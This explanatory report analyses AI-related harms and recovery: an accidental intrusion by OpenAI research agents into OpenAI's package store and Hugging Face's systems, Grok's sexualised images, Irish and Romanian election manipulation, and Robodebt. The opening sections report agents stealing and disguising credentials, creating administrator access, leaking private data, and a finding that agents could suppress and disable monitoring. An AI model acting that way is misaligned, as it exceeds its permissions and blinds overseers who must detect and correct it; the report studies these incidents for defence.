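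A defence can also weaken recovery. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The filters presumably make some attacks less likely, but here they delayed the response to an attack. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready before an incident, but does not conclude that providers should remove the filters.

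### Noticing the hit

Everyone aboard the *Samuel B. Roberts* knew at once that the ship had struck a mine, but a computer intrusion can go unnoticed for days, and recovery can't begin until somebody detects it. The dates from June and July show how long detection took in this case.

| Event | Began | First alert | Staff understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain control of OpenAI's package store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 9 days |
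| Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | During the attack | By 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 9 days |

A lack of alerts explains only part of these delays. In June an alert came within a day and responders found the right test, but they misjudged how serious it was. At Hugging Face, according to noze, several monitoring systems produced signals over the weekend, but the company did not raise their priority or connect them in time. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

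OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came from a separate intrusion into its own systems, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack first, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role.

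For a given deadline, the chance of recovery can be written as

P(recovery) = P(noticed in time) × P(repaired in time given noticed).

If staff have a 0.5 chance of noticing an intrusion soon enough and a 0.9 chance of then repairing the damage, P(recovery) is 0.45. Perfect repair would raise it only to 0.5, while certain detection would raise it to 0.9. Earlier detection can also reduce the damage. If Hugging Face had cut off the agents an hour after they first ran commands on its machines, they would probably not have gained administrator-level access, which took them most of 13 hours.

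Computer scientists recognised that detection was important long before AI agents existed. Schneier compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. After the worm, the US government funded an emergency coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In the late 1990s, Robert Ellison and colleagues at the institute defined survivability as a system's ability to fulfil its mission in good time despite attacks, failures or accidents.

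Ellison and colleagues' scheme has three main parts. Resistance means keeping attackers out. Recognition means detecting an attack and working out how far the damage extends. Recovery means limiting the damage, keeping essential services going and then restoring the rest. Ellison and colleagues assumed that some attacks would succeed however well a system was defended, and they wanted systems to change in response to past attacks. Unlike the naval scheme, theirs lists detection separately and includes much of damage limitation under recovery.

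The US military's Cyber Survivability Endorsement groups its requirements for new weapon systems under the headings prevent, mitigate, recover and adapt. "Mitigate" includes monitoring for unusual activity and keeping a damaged system usable, while "adapt" covers managing a system's configuration as threats change. OpenAI's repair in early July suggests why recovery alone may not be enough. The company restored a working package store and closed the flaws it knew about, but kept giving impossible tasks to persistent agents that shared the store.

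Early warning limits damage, which is a reason to put monitoring under mitigation, but it also starts the recovery. A planner who counts monitoring under only one of these headings will underestimate its value. The Carnegie Mellon arrangement fits this break-in better, especially because recognition includes working out the extent of the damage. Hugging Face could replace only the credentials it knew or suspected the agents had taken. According to noze, a simple search of the company's logs found just a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised the rest.

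An intruder can also cause detection to fail. Boone reports that California's complaint cites an OpenAI finding, published in October 2026, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. P(noticed in time) then depends on the intruder's ability as much as the other factors do.

### Restored service and lost secrecy

Hugging Face could restore its service because its staff could rebuild a compromised machine from clean software and check its published packages against a record of what they should contain. Jason Lemkin similarly used an earlier checkpoint to recover the database that Replit's agent had deleted. A sound copy can replace what was lost, largely regardless of how the damage occurred.

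If a company rebuilds a server from a clean copy but keeps the same passwords and keys, anyone who copied them can get back in. On 19 July, for example, agents running on a different research model in OpenAI's systems found key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of the package store. They used it to create new administrator credentials, which the store accepted. A clean reinstallation with the old key would not have kept them out.

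Stolen credentials are easier to deal with than other secrets because the owner can cancel them, which makes the thief's copy useless. Cancelling only prevents later use, so the time taken to notice the theft matters again. Agents could go on using the key in OpenAI's package store until the company discovered the theft.

According to noze, Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk extraction from its internal database, which would have been the largest possible loss. But OpenAI reports smaller losses. Its agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and copied a private archive of test material, in encrypted form, into a public dataset. Other agents put rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI and Hugging Face can delete the copies they find, but they cannot recall any that others have made.

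The secrets in this case were mostly software code and material for testing AI models, so the permanent harm may be small. If the solutions to a test have leaked, its developers can write new tasks to make the test usable again, though the old answers would remain known.

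## Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its AI chatbot, Grok, edit photographs to undress the people in them, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. As with the private files that leaked from Hugging Face, anyone could save the pictures and post them again, but the pictures showed identifiable people.

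### The wave and X's restrictions

xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European campaign and research group AI Forensics. Over the following months, users increasingly asked Grok's account on X for things like a picture of a particular woman in a bikini.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, a 14-fold increase. Users did not have to trick Grok into making the sexualised images. In AI Forensics' data, 95 per cent of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other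 people's posts, so a woman could find an altered version of her photograph directly beneath the original.

X tightened the rules in steps. On 8 January (AI Forensics gives the 9th) it limited image creation to paying users. Verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before this and made virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the volume would have fallen by 78 per cent, but subscribers could still have used Grok to digitally undress anyone they chose.

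About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could still generate sexual content in private on Grok's app and website.

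The restrictions made a large difference on X itself. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. In June, researchers told Wired that the new filters seemed to have reduced "undressing" images of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the filters were circulating openly.

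French authorities began investigating on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Ofcom welcomed the measures X took in mid-January but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

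The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

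### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified whether those images were sexual. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images were sexualised.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised and scaled that up to an estimated total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day's output, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

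| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

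Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. The larger figure includes men and children, and it counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its sampling error is tiny, but sampling error matters for the Center's best-known number, 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Center scaled that number up from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

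These methods classify what a picture shows, so they can't establish whether the person agreed to it or even exists. They also don't give the number of victims, since one woman may appear in many images. Even if nine in ten of the 1.8 million images were consensual or fictional, Grok would still have posted 180,000 images of real people who hadn't consented, in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

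### Harm that grows by copying

In naval terms, the target is most naturally the person depicted, and the hit occurs when someone makes or first shares the image. On X, making and sharing happened together because Grok posted its images publicly. On Grok's app or website, a user can make an image and keep it for months before sharing it, and the person depicted may never find out.

She can do little about her own susceptibility. Even keeping photographs off social media may not protect her, since a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers alleges that abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming pictures (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The company running the tool has far more control. The fall from about half to under a tenth within a couple of weeks is good evidence that xAI could have prevented much of this harm.

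Vulnerability depends on how far the image spreads. A hole in a ship's hull has a definite size, even if the flooding gets worse, but strangers can copy an image indefinitely. Suppose there is one copy at first, the number doubles every 12 hours, and each copy independently has a 0.95 chance of being found and deleted. The chance of deleting every copy falls from 0.95 at the start to 0.81 (0.95^4) after 24 hours, when there are four copies, and to 0.44 after 48 hours, when there are 16.

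Real copies are not independent in this way. Software can match images by their digital fingerprints and remove hundreds of identical copies at once, which raises the true chance of complete removal. But no platform can reach a copy saved on somebody's phone, and a single such copy reduces that chance to zero. Nobody can check whether one exists. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many people are still likely to come across the image after a day, a month or a year.

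Removing a fake also leaves the original photograph in place, and anyone with a suitable tool can make a new fake from it. The person pictured can't prevent this by changing her face, the way she could replace a stolen password.

### How well removal works

In an experiment reported in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers tested X's removal process by uploading 50 AI-generated nude images and reporting half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity in more than three weeks.

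Both groups were small, but a difference of 25 to nil is not chance. X could evidently delete an image within about a day. The outcomes seem to have differed because copyright reports carried legal weight while the nudity reports relied on X's own policy. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), the University of Michigan's account, interprets the result this way. The experiment measured how long X took to act on a report about one post, and did not test whether anyone could find copies elsewhere.

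Platforms' published removal times have a similar limitation. They usually count from when somebody reports the content, as *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) points out. If a woman finds and reports a picture five days after it was posted, and the platform deletes it two days later, the picture has circulated for a week, but the platform will record a delay of two days.

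The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still up on 15 January, about a week or more after Grok made them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. One would expect a platform to remove such images first. Some images also remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

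Search results can remain even after a whole website is shut down. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched in late September 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. For 26 members, Google still returned records from sites that authorities had shut down. Ten of them had results from CFAKE, a site seized almost four months earlier. These results no longer lead to a picture, but anyone who searches for the politician's name can still see that name next to the site's.

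Whether victims recover is a separate question from how many copies of the images survive. Shultz and colleagues cite research by the organisation HateAid, which found that 22 per cent of women in politics affected by digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether. That figure covers digital violence in general, and considering withdrawal is not the same as withdrawing, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of Grok's images on people. It does suggest that some of the harm lies in decisions about work and public life, and deleting a picture may come too late to change them.

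Legal redress has been slow. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on suits over Grok, including the one by the Tennessee teenagers and others by people who say it made naked images from their childhood photographs. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it misled consumers about the safety of its products. SpaceX has estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

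Compensation can pay for counselling or lost earnings, but it doesn't delete the images. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato has asked the court for a different remedy, an order making xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. For Asato, this would be prevention, since it would protect her from further images.

Prosecuting users might deter others. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of posts from 7 January, found that a few prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse. It also identified at least partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders.

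### The US removal duty

The Take It Down Act, signed by President Trump in May 2025, mainly addresses recoverability. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). Quick removal also limits damage, because people have less time to make copies.

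The best argument for the duty is that it applies whatever tool produced the image, even an anonymous foreign website or a model running on a home computer, and the victim doesn't have to identify the person who made it. The experiment on X also gives some reason to expect that platforms will act faster when the law requires it.

Evidence of results is limited so far. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that, of 16 apps and platforms checked, all but Apple had some kind of reporting form by the deadline. Having a form doesn't show that a platform removes images, and in May Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to publish data on how they handle removal requests. The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" companies that appeared to have no removal process, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate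 images* (2026) advises victims to report a platform that misses the 48-hour limit. As of early December, the FTC does not seem to have announced a lawsuit or settlement under the duty.

The takedown duty has weaknesses that better compliance would not fix. It depends on the victim finding the image, and an edited copy may not count as identical. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that people may also file abusive requests to get lawful, consensual images taken down.

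### The EU ban

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban intended to prevent harm. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which prohibits the sale or use of AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers can still sell image generators if they build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

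Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, argues in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". The figures from January support her argument, since Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day and individual removal requests could hardly have kept up. An effective filter protects everybody, including people who would never have learned that an image of them existed.

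On the ban's first day, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most relied on a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they have consent. None of the ten sites tested rejected a photorealistic picture because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free. The picture was AI-generated to avoid using a real person, so the test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law. The tenth site, which appeared to have been taken down, was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

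One day is too short a trial, but sites that exist to digitally undress people have little reason to install a filter, and those outside Europe may be hard to fine. The Commission has started by asking Google, Apple and Meta, which lead users to these sites, what they do to stop such apps from spreading through their services. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best approach when the EU could enforce its pre-existing rules against X.

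The ban may also not cover much of what Grok produced. Read literally, it excludes a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, and most published counts of the Grok images include such pictures. AI Forensics objects that legal definitions centred on explicit content leave out other harmful alterations, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines about the ban's scope.

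A wider definition can also expose a ban to constitutional challenge. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both Grok and nudification apps but thinks xAI is probably right because the law is so broad. If the court agrees, Minnesota will have to rely on measures that work after an image has been made until it can pass a narrower ban.

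## Election deepfakes in Ireland and Romania's annulled vote

Three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a Facebook account posted a fabricated video news report in which the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrew from the race. The Grok images harmed the people they depicted, but this video could also harm its viewers, because anyone who believed it might not vote. Ten months earlier, Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after finding that a campaign had misused digital technologies, including AI. Romania reran the whole election, while Ireland had less than three days to correct the falsehood before people voted.

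### The fabricated withdrawal

The video imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. According to the Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), an AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that Connolly had quit, and a fake Connolly confirmed it. A fake political correspondent then said there would be no vote on Friday and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the government's AI advisory council, found the video so realistic that he checked other news sites, according to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*.

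A withdrawal was also plausible because a third candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning on 5 October. But his name stayed on the ballot paper and the election went ahead. Anyone who remembered this had good reason to doubt that Connolly's withdrawal would cancel the vote.

Ireland's Electoral Commission had no legal powers in force against online disinformation, so it relied on a voluntary arrangement with the platforms. According to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*, the commission's chief executive, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 10.30 p.m. and contacted Meta, Facebook's owner, before midnight. By morning Meta had suspended the account. In RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, O'Leary says his staff caught the video within minutes of its appearance.

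The Irish Times reports that the video was live for almost 12 hours. If O'Leary is right about the first few minutes, most of that time passed after the Commission had alerted Meta. The Commission understood the problem at once but could not remove the video itself, whereas in the Hugging Face break-in, staff lost days working out what their alerts meant. It is unclear which message prompted the removal, since The Irish Times says Meta acted after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it.

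Facebook users viewed the video almost 30,000 times and shared it nearly 200 times. Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports tens of thousands of views on Facebook and X. X left its copies up and said it would label them "manipulated media". A YouTube channel carrying similar videos was still active on Wednesday morning. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* found that some of them had been there for over a month. In another fake from the same source, a presenter announced that 56 per cent of the ballots coming in were spoilt.

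Connolly called the video malicious and said she was "absolutely still a candidate" (Carey, 2025, *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race*). The Commission urged voters to consider who was telling them something and to check it elsewhere. The best correction probably came on Friday, when polling stations opened with Connolly's name on the ballot. Voting does not correct most election falsehoods this way. For example, nothing a voter sees at a polling station will disprove a video claiming that officials are rigging the count.

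### Whether it changed any votes

The video did not change the winner. A poll published the week before had put Connolly on 38 per cent and Humphreys on 20, and Connolly won by nearly half a million votes. Even if every Facebook view had come from a different Connolly supporter who then stayed at home, she would still have won easily.

It could still have kept some people from voting. Turnout was 45.8 per cent, 1.9 percentage points higher than in 2018, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. But 30,000 people are about 0.8 per cent of the 3.6 million registered voters, so the overall rise could easily hide a loss of that size.

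*Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), published by Ireland's Electoral Commission (Coimisiún Toghcháin), followed 1,312 people through three rounds of questions. The video appeared during the second round, which ran from 17 to 23 October, so the survey looks well timed to detect an effect. But if 30,000 registered voters saw the video, a sample of this size would include about 11 of them, and if one in ten believed it, only about one person in the sample would have. The survey is large enough to measure opinion across the country but far too small to measure an effect on so few people.

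The video's effect on trust is also hard to measure. After the election, 84 per cent of respondents agreed that elections are conducted in accordance with the law, and 72 per cent thought they are well managed. Some of these indicators were lower than in November 2024. The video may have contributed, but so may a bitter argument over who could get onto the ballot. About one voter in eight cast an invalid vote, and 27 per cent of respondents who had spoilt their ballots blamed an unfair process for selecting candidates.

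Vote totals may be the wrong measure of the Connolly video's harm. The Irish Examiner's *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?* (2025) argues that the video did not obviously favour either candidate, unless its makers aimed it at particular groups, and that they more likely wanted to spread confusion or distrust. Nobody has publicly identified them.

The same uncertainty would matter more in a closer election. Fake audio of the Slovak party leader Michal Šimečka circulated just before the general election of September 2023, which he lost. Some people suspected that the audio cost him votes, but the result alone can't show whether it did.

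In naval terms, each voter can be treated as a target that is hit when they watch the video. Susceptibility is the chance that a voter sees the video, and vulnerability depends on whether they believe it and act on it. Recoverability is the chance that accurate information changes their mind before they vote. Unlike a ship's crew, a voter who has been fooled doesn't know it, so they have no reason to report the damage or look for a correction.

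### Corrections, labels and warnings

The withdrawal video got unusually quick attention. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, describe what happened to less famous material. Their organisation, EDMO Ireland, monitors disinformation. During the campaign, it flagged 177 items that seemed to break the platforms' rules. X did not take part in the scheme. The main categories of flagged items were as follows.

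| Type of item | Flagged | Platforms acted on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal election-day content | 49 | 49 | 100% |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| Election-related disinformation | 85 | 13 | 15% |

The illegal content was mostly photographs of ballots, which people in Ireland may not share until the polls close. As in the experiment with nude images on X, platforms responded far more reliably when the request had legal backing. The difference between 100 and 15 per cent is too large to dismiss, even though these are not random samples of what was online.

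Removing false material stops more people from seeing it but doesn't help those who already have, and the platforms did little to correct what those people believed. O'Brien and Culloty documented no corrective information on Meta's platforms, YouTube or LinkedIn before the election, and TikTok did not update its fact-checking page during the election. ISD and Hope and Courage Collective's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) found that only 4 per cent of 172 false or misleading posts carried any added information, and that 14 per cent of 43 posts with AI-made media carried an AI label. YouTube labelled the withdrawal video as synthetic, but Facebook did not. YouTube's label is not part of the video file, so it disappears if somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

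A fact-check may not reach the people who need it. During the campaign, a fabricated quotation attributed to a High Court judge cast doubt on the legality of the nominations. Fabricating it did not require AI, and it received more than 100,000 views on X, over three times as many as the Connolly video had on Facebook. The Journal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland, had debunked the quotation. EDMO Ireland sent Meta that fact-check along with six versions of the claim, but Meta declined to act on any of them.

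Experiments also suggest that video is not always the most persuasive format. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes research in which people encountered invented stories about the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. In the first study, 6 per cent of those who read a text version later "remembered" the fake event, compared with 14 per cent for audio or video deepfakes and 25 per cent for a higher-quality version made with a paid service.

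Voting intentions followed a different pattern. The paid-for deepfake of Harris reduced participants' desire to vote for him by 23 per cent, but an audio-only version reduced it by 31 per cent. The deepfakes of McDonald did not affect voting intentions. The content of a story may therefore matter more than the quality of the fake.

False memories also make correction harder. A falsehood tends to keep affecting people's judgements after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". A voter may accept that a video was fake and still think slightly worse of the politician in it. Analysts will therefore overestimate recoverability if they count everyone who saw a correction as recovered.

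Another drawback of general warnings about fake video is that they can make people doubt real video too. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a study that Utah Valley University (2026) ran in autumn 2024. Almost 60 per cent of participants who saw a deepfake video said it was real, while participants identified real videos as authentic only 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a warning to distrust online video reduced both figures by a third. Belief in the fakes would fall from 60 to 40 per cent, but belief in genuine videos would fall from 50 to 33 per cent, and politicians would find it easier to dismiss real recordings of themselves. A specific correction, such as "Connolly is still a candidate", avoids this problem because it gives people no reason to doubt anything else.

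The participants most confident in their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong. This limits the value of the Commission's advice to check other sources, since people who feel sure about a video are probably the least likely to check it. Scannell checked because the news surprised him, and he presumably knew how good a fake could be, since he studies AI.

### When the time for recovery runs out

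*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) notes that election falsehoods spread quickly and can be hard to counter in the days before a vote. Inoculation means warning people about a false claim before they meet it. The Commission could not have predicted this particular video, but it could prepare voters for similar fakes by telling them early in any campaign that a candidate's withdrawal does not cancel an election.

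The closer to the vote a false video appears, the less a correction can achieve. Suppose corrections reach and persuade half of the people who still believe the video each day. If it appears three days before the vote, an eighth of those it fooled still believe it on polling day. If it appears one day before, half of them do. If it appears on polling day, even a good correction has hardly any time to reach people.

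The Connolly video appeared on a Tuesday evening and the polls opened on Friday morning. If the account had posted it on Thursday evening and Meta had taken the same 12 hours to remove it, the video would still have been online when voting began. Ordinary response times also leave little margin. TikTok took six hours on average to respond to items that EDMO Ireland flagged, Meta eight and LinkedIn about 20, and many items stayed up for days.

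People can correct a false belief at any time, but they can't change a vote, or cast one they missed, after the polls close. The vote is then unrecoverable unless somebody can reopen the election. In Ireland that requires a petition to the High Court within seven days of the result. *Ireland Presidential Election 24 October 2025* (ODIHR, 2026), a report by European election monitors, explains that only candidates, their agents and the Director of Public Prosecutions may file one. They must also pay a large deposit, and the law sets no deadline for the court's decision. If the election had been close, a petitioner would have had seven days to gather evidence of an effect that researchers have been unable to measure in a year.

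### Romania's annulled first round

Romania did reopen an election, after the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November 2024. A losing candidate complained, and the constitutional court ordered a recount. According to a text from the European Court of Human Rights, the constitutional court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified intelligence about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election.

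AI had a smaller and vaguer role in Romania than in Ireland. OSW's *Romania* (2024) quotes the court's finding that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence", which denied the other candidates equal opportunities. The court also objected that the campaign's funding was not transparent. The declassified intelligence, as Verfassungsblog (2024) summarises it, described manipulation of TikTok, suspicious financial transactions and interference by a foreign state. None of this requires a deepfake, and the annulment was not based on any one fabricated video. Romania is therefore better evidence about recovery from a manipulated election than about what AI can do to one.

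The target in this case is the election as a whole, and the manipulation was spread over weeks of campaigning. Nobody knows how many votes it changed, but fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a small effect could have altered who reached the second round.

The court's defenders mainly argue that it had to act before the damage became permanent, because annulment would have been far more disruptive once a president had begun a five-year term. Critics also object that the court acted on its own initiative. When Matei raised this in *Marian Enache, President of the Constitutional Court of Romania*, Enache replied that the constitution makes the court responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. He said the laws on how others bring a case to the court do not prevent it from acting alone in exceptional situations. *The Annulment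 of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) describes the ruling as a militant defence of democracy, in line with European standards that allow annulment in exceptional circumstances, but also sets out the case that it was judicial overreach.

Those standards come partly from the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe. Its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* recommends annulment only as a last resort. It also recommends that the highest electoral body decide and a court review the decision, whereas in Romania the constitutional court decided alone. Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025) highlights another recommendation, that an annulment should not rest solely on classified information and should clearly state the violations and the evidence.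 Iohannis's declassification partly meets this recommendation, but an intelligence summary can report conclusions without showing how they were reached, which leaves the public little to check.

In its commentary *Venice Commission*, the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The Commission did not go that far. According to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025), the Commission's report addressed the general question, not the facts of the Romanian case.

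The disagreement is partly about how sure a court has to be that manipulation changed the outcome. If leaving a wrongly elected president in office were ten times as harmful as an unnecessary rerun, a rerun would be justified when the chance of that was above about one in ten. Nobody could estimate that chance confidently in Romania, so the argument was largely about who should decide and on what evidence. The critics seem to have the stronger case on those points, although following the recommended procedure might have taken longer than the two days that remained.

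### The rerun as recovery

Romanians voted again on 4 and 18 May 2025, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat the nationalist George Simion in the second round. Until then the country had no newly elected president. The court extended Iohannis's term, but he resigned in February and an acting president took over. The second round came 161 days later than planned. The state had to pay for two more rounds of voting, the candidates had to campaign again, and more than nine million votes from November were discarded. All of this is interim harm, and most of it came from the recovery measure rather than the manipulation.

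The rerun also didn't restore the original contest. In March the authorities barred Georgescu from standing, so people who had voted for him without being deceived lost their candidate as well as their original vote. Simion, whom Georgescu backed, took about 41 per cent in the new first round, compared with Georgescu's 23 per cent in November. The May result therefore can't show how Romanians would have voted in November without the manipulation.

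The Venice Commission had warned that cancelled elections could reduce voters' interest and turnout, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). Turnout was about 53 per cent in both the annulled first round and its rerun, then rose to about 65 per cent in the runoff. But turnout is a poor measure of trust, because people may vote out of anger or because they think the stakes are high.

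The Commission was also concerned that voters be able to trust that their vote is final. After losing in May, Simion asked the constitutional court to annul that result too, alleging foreign interference. The court refused, but its earlier annulment had given losing candidates a reason to ask for another.

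## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments from about 433,000 people. The government had no proper legal basis for these claims and later refunded almost all the money it had collected. Economic harm looks like the easiest kind to repair because any dollar can replace a lost one, whereas Romania could not give voters back the votes they cast in November 2024.

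Robodebt compared two sets of records and did a division that anyone could check on paper, without using machine learning. It is a useful case because both the harm and the repair are unusually well documented. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers its findings in more detail. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement with the victims, gives the sums involved. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

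### How averaging created debts

The benefit a person can receive in Australia depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, while their employers reported income to the tax office, sometimes as a single total for the year. The Robodebt system compared the two. If they differed and the recipient did not explain the difference, it divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as what the recipient had actually earned in each.

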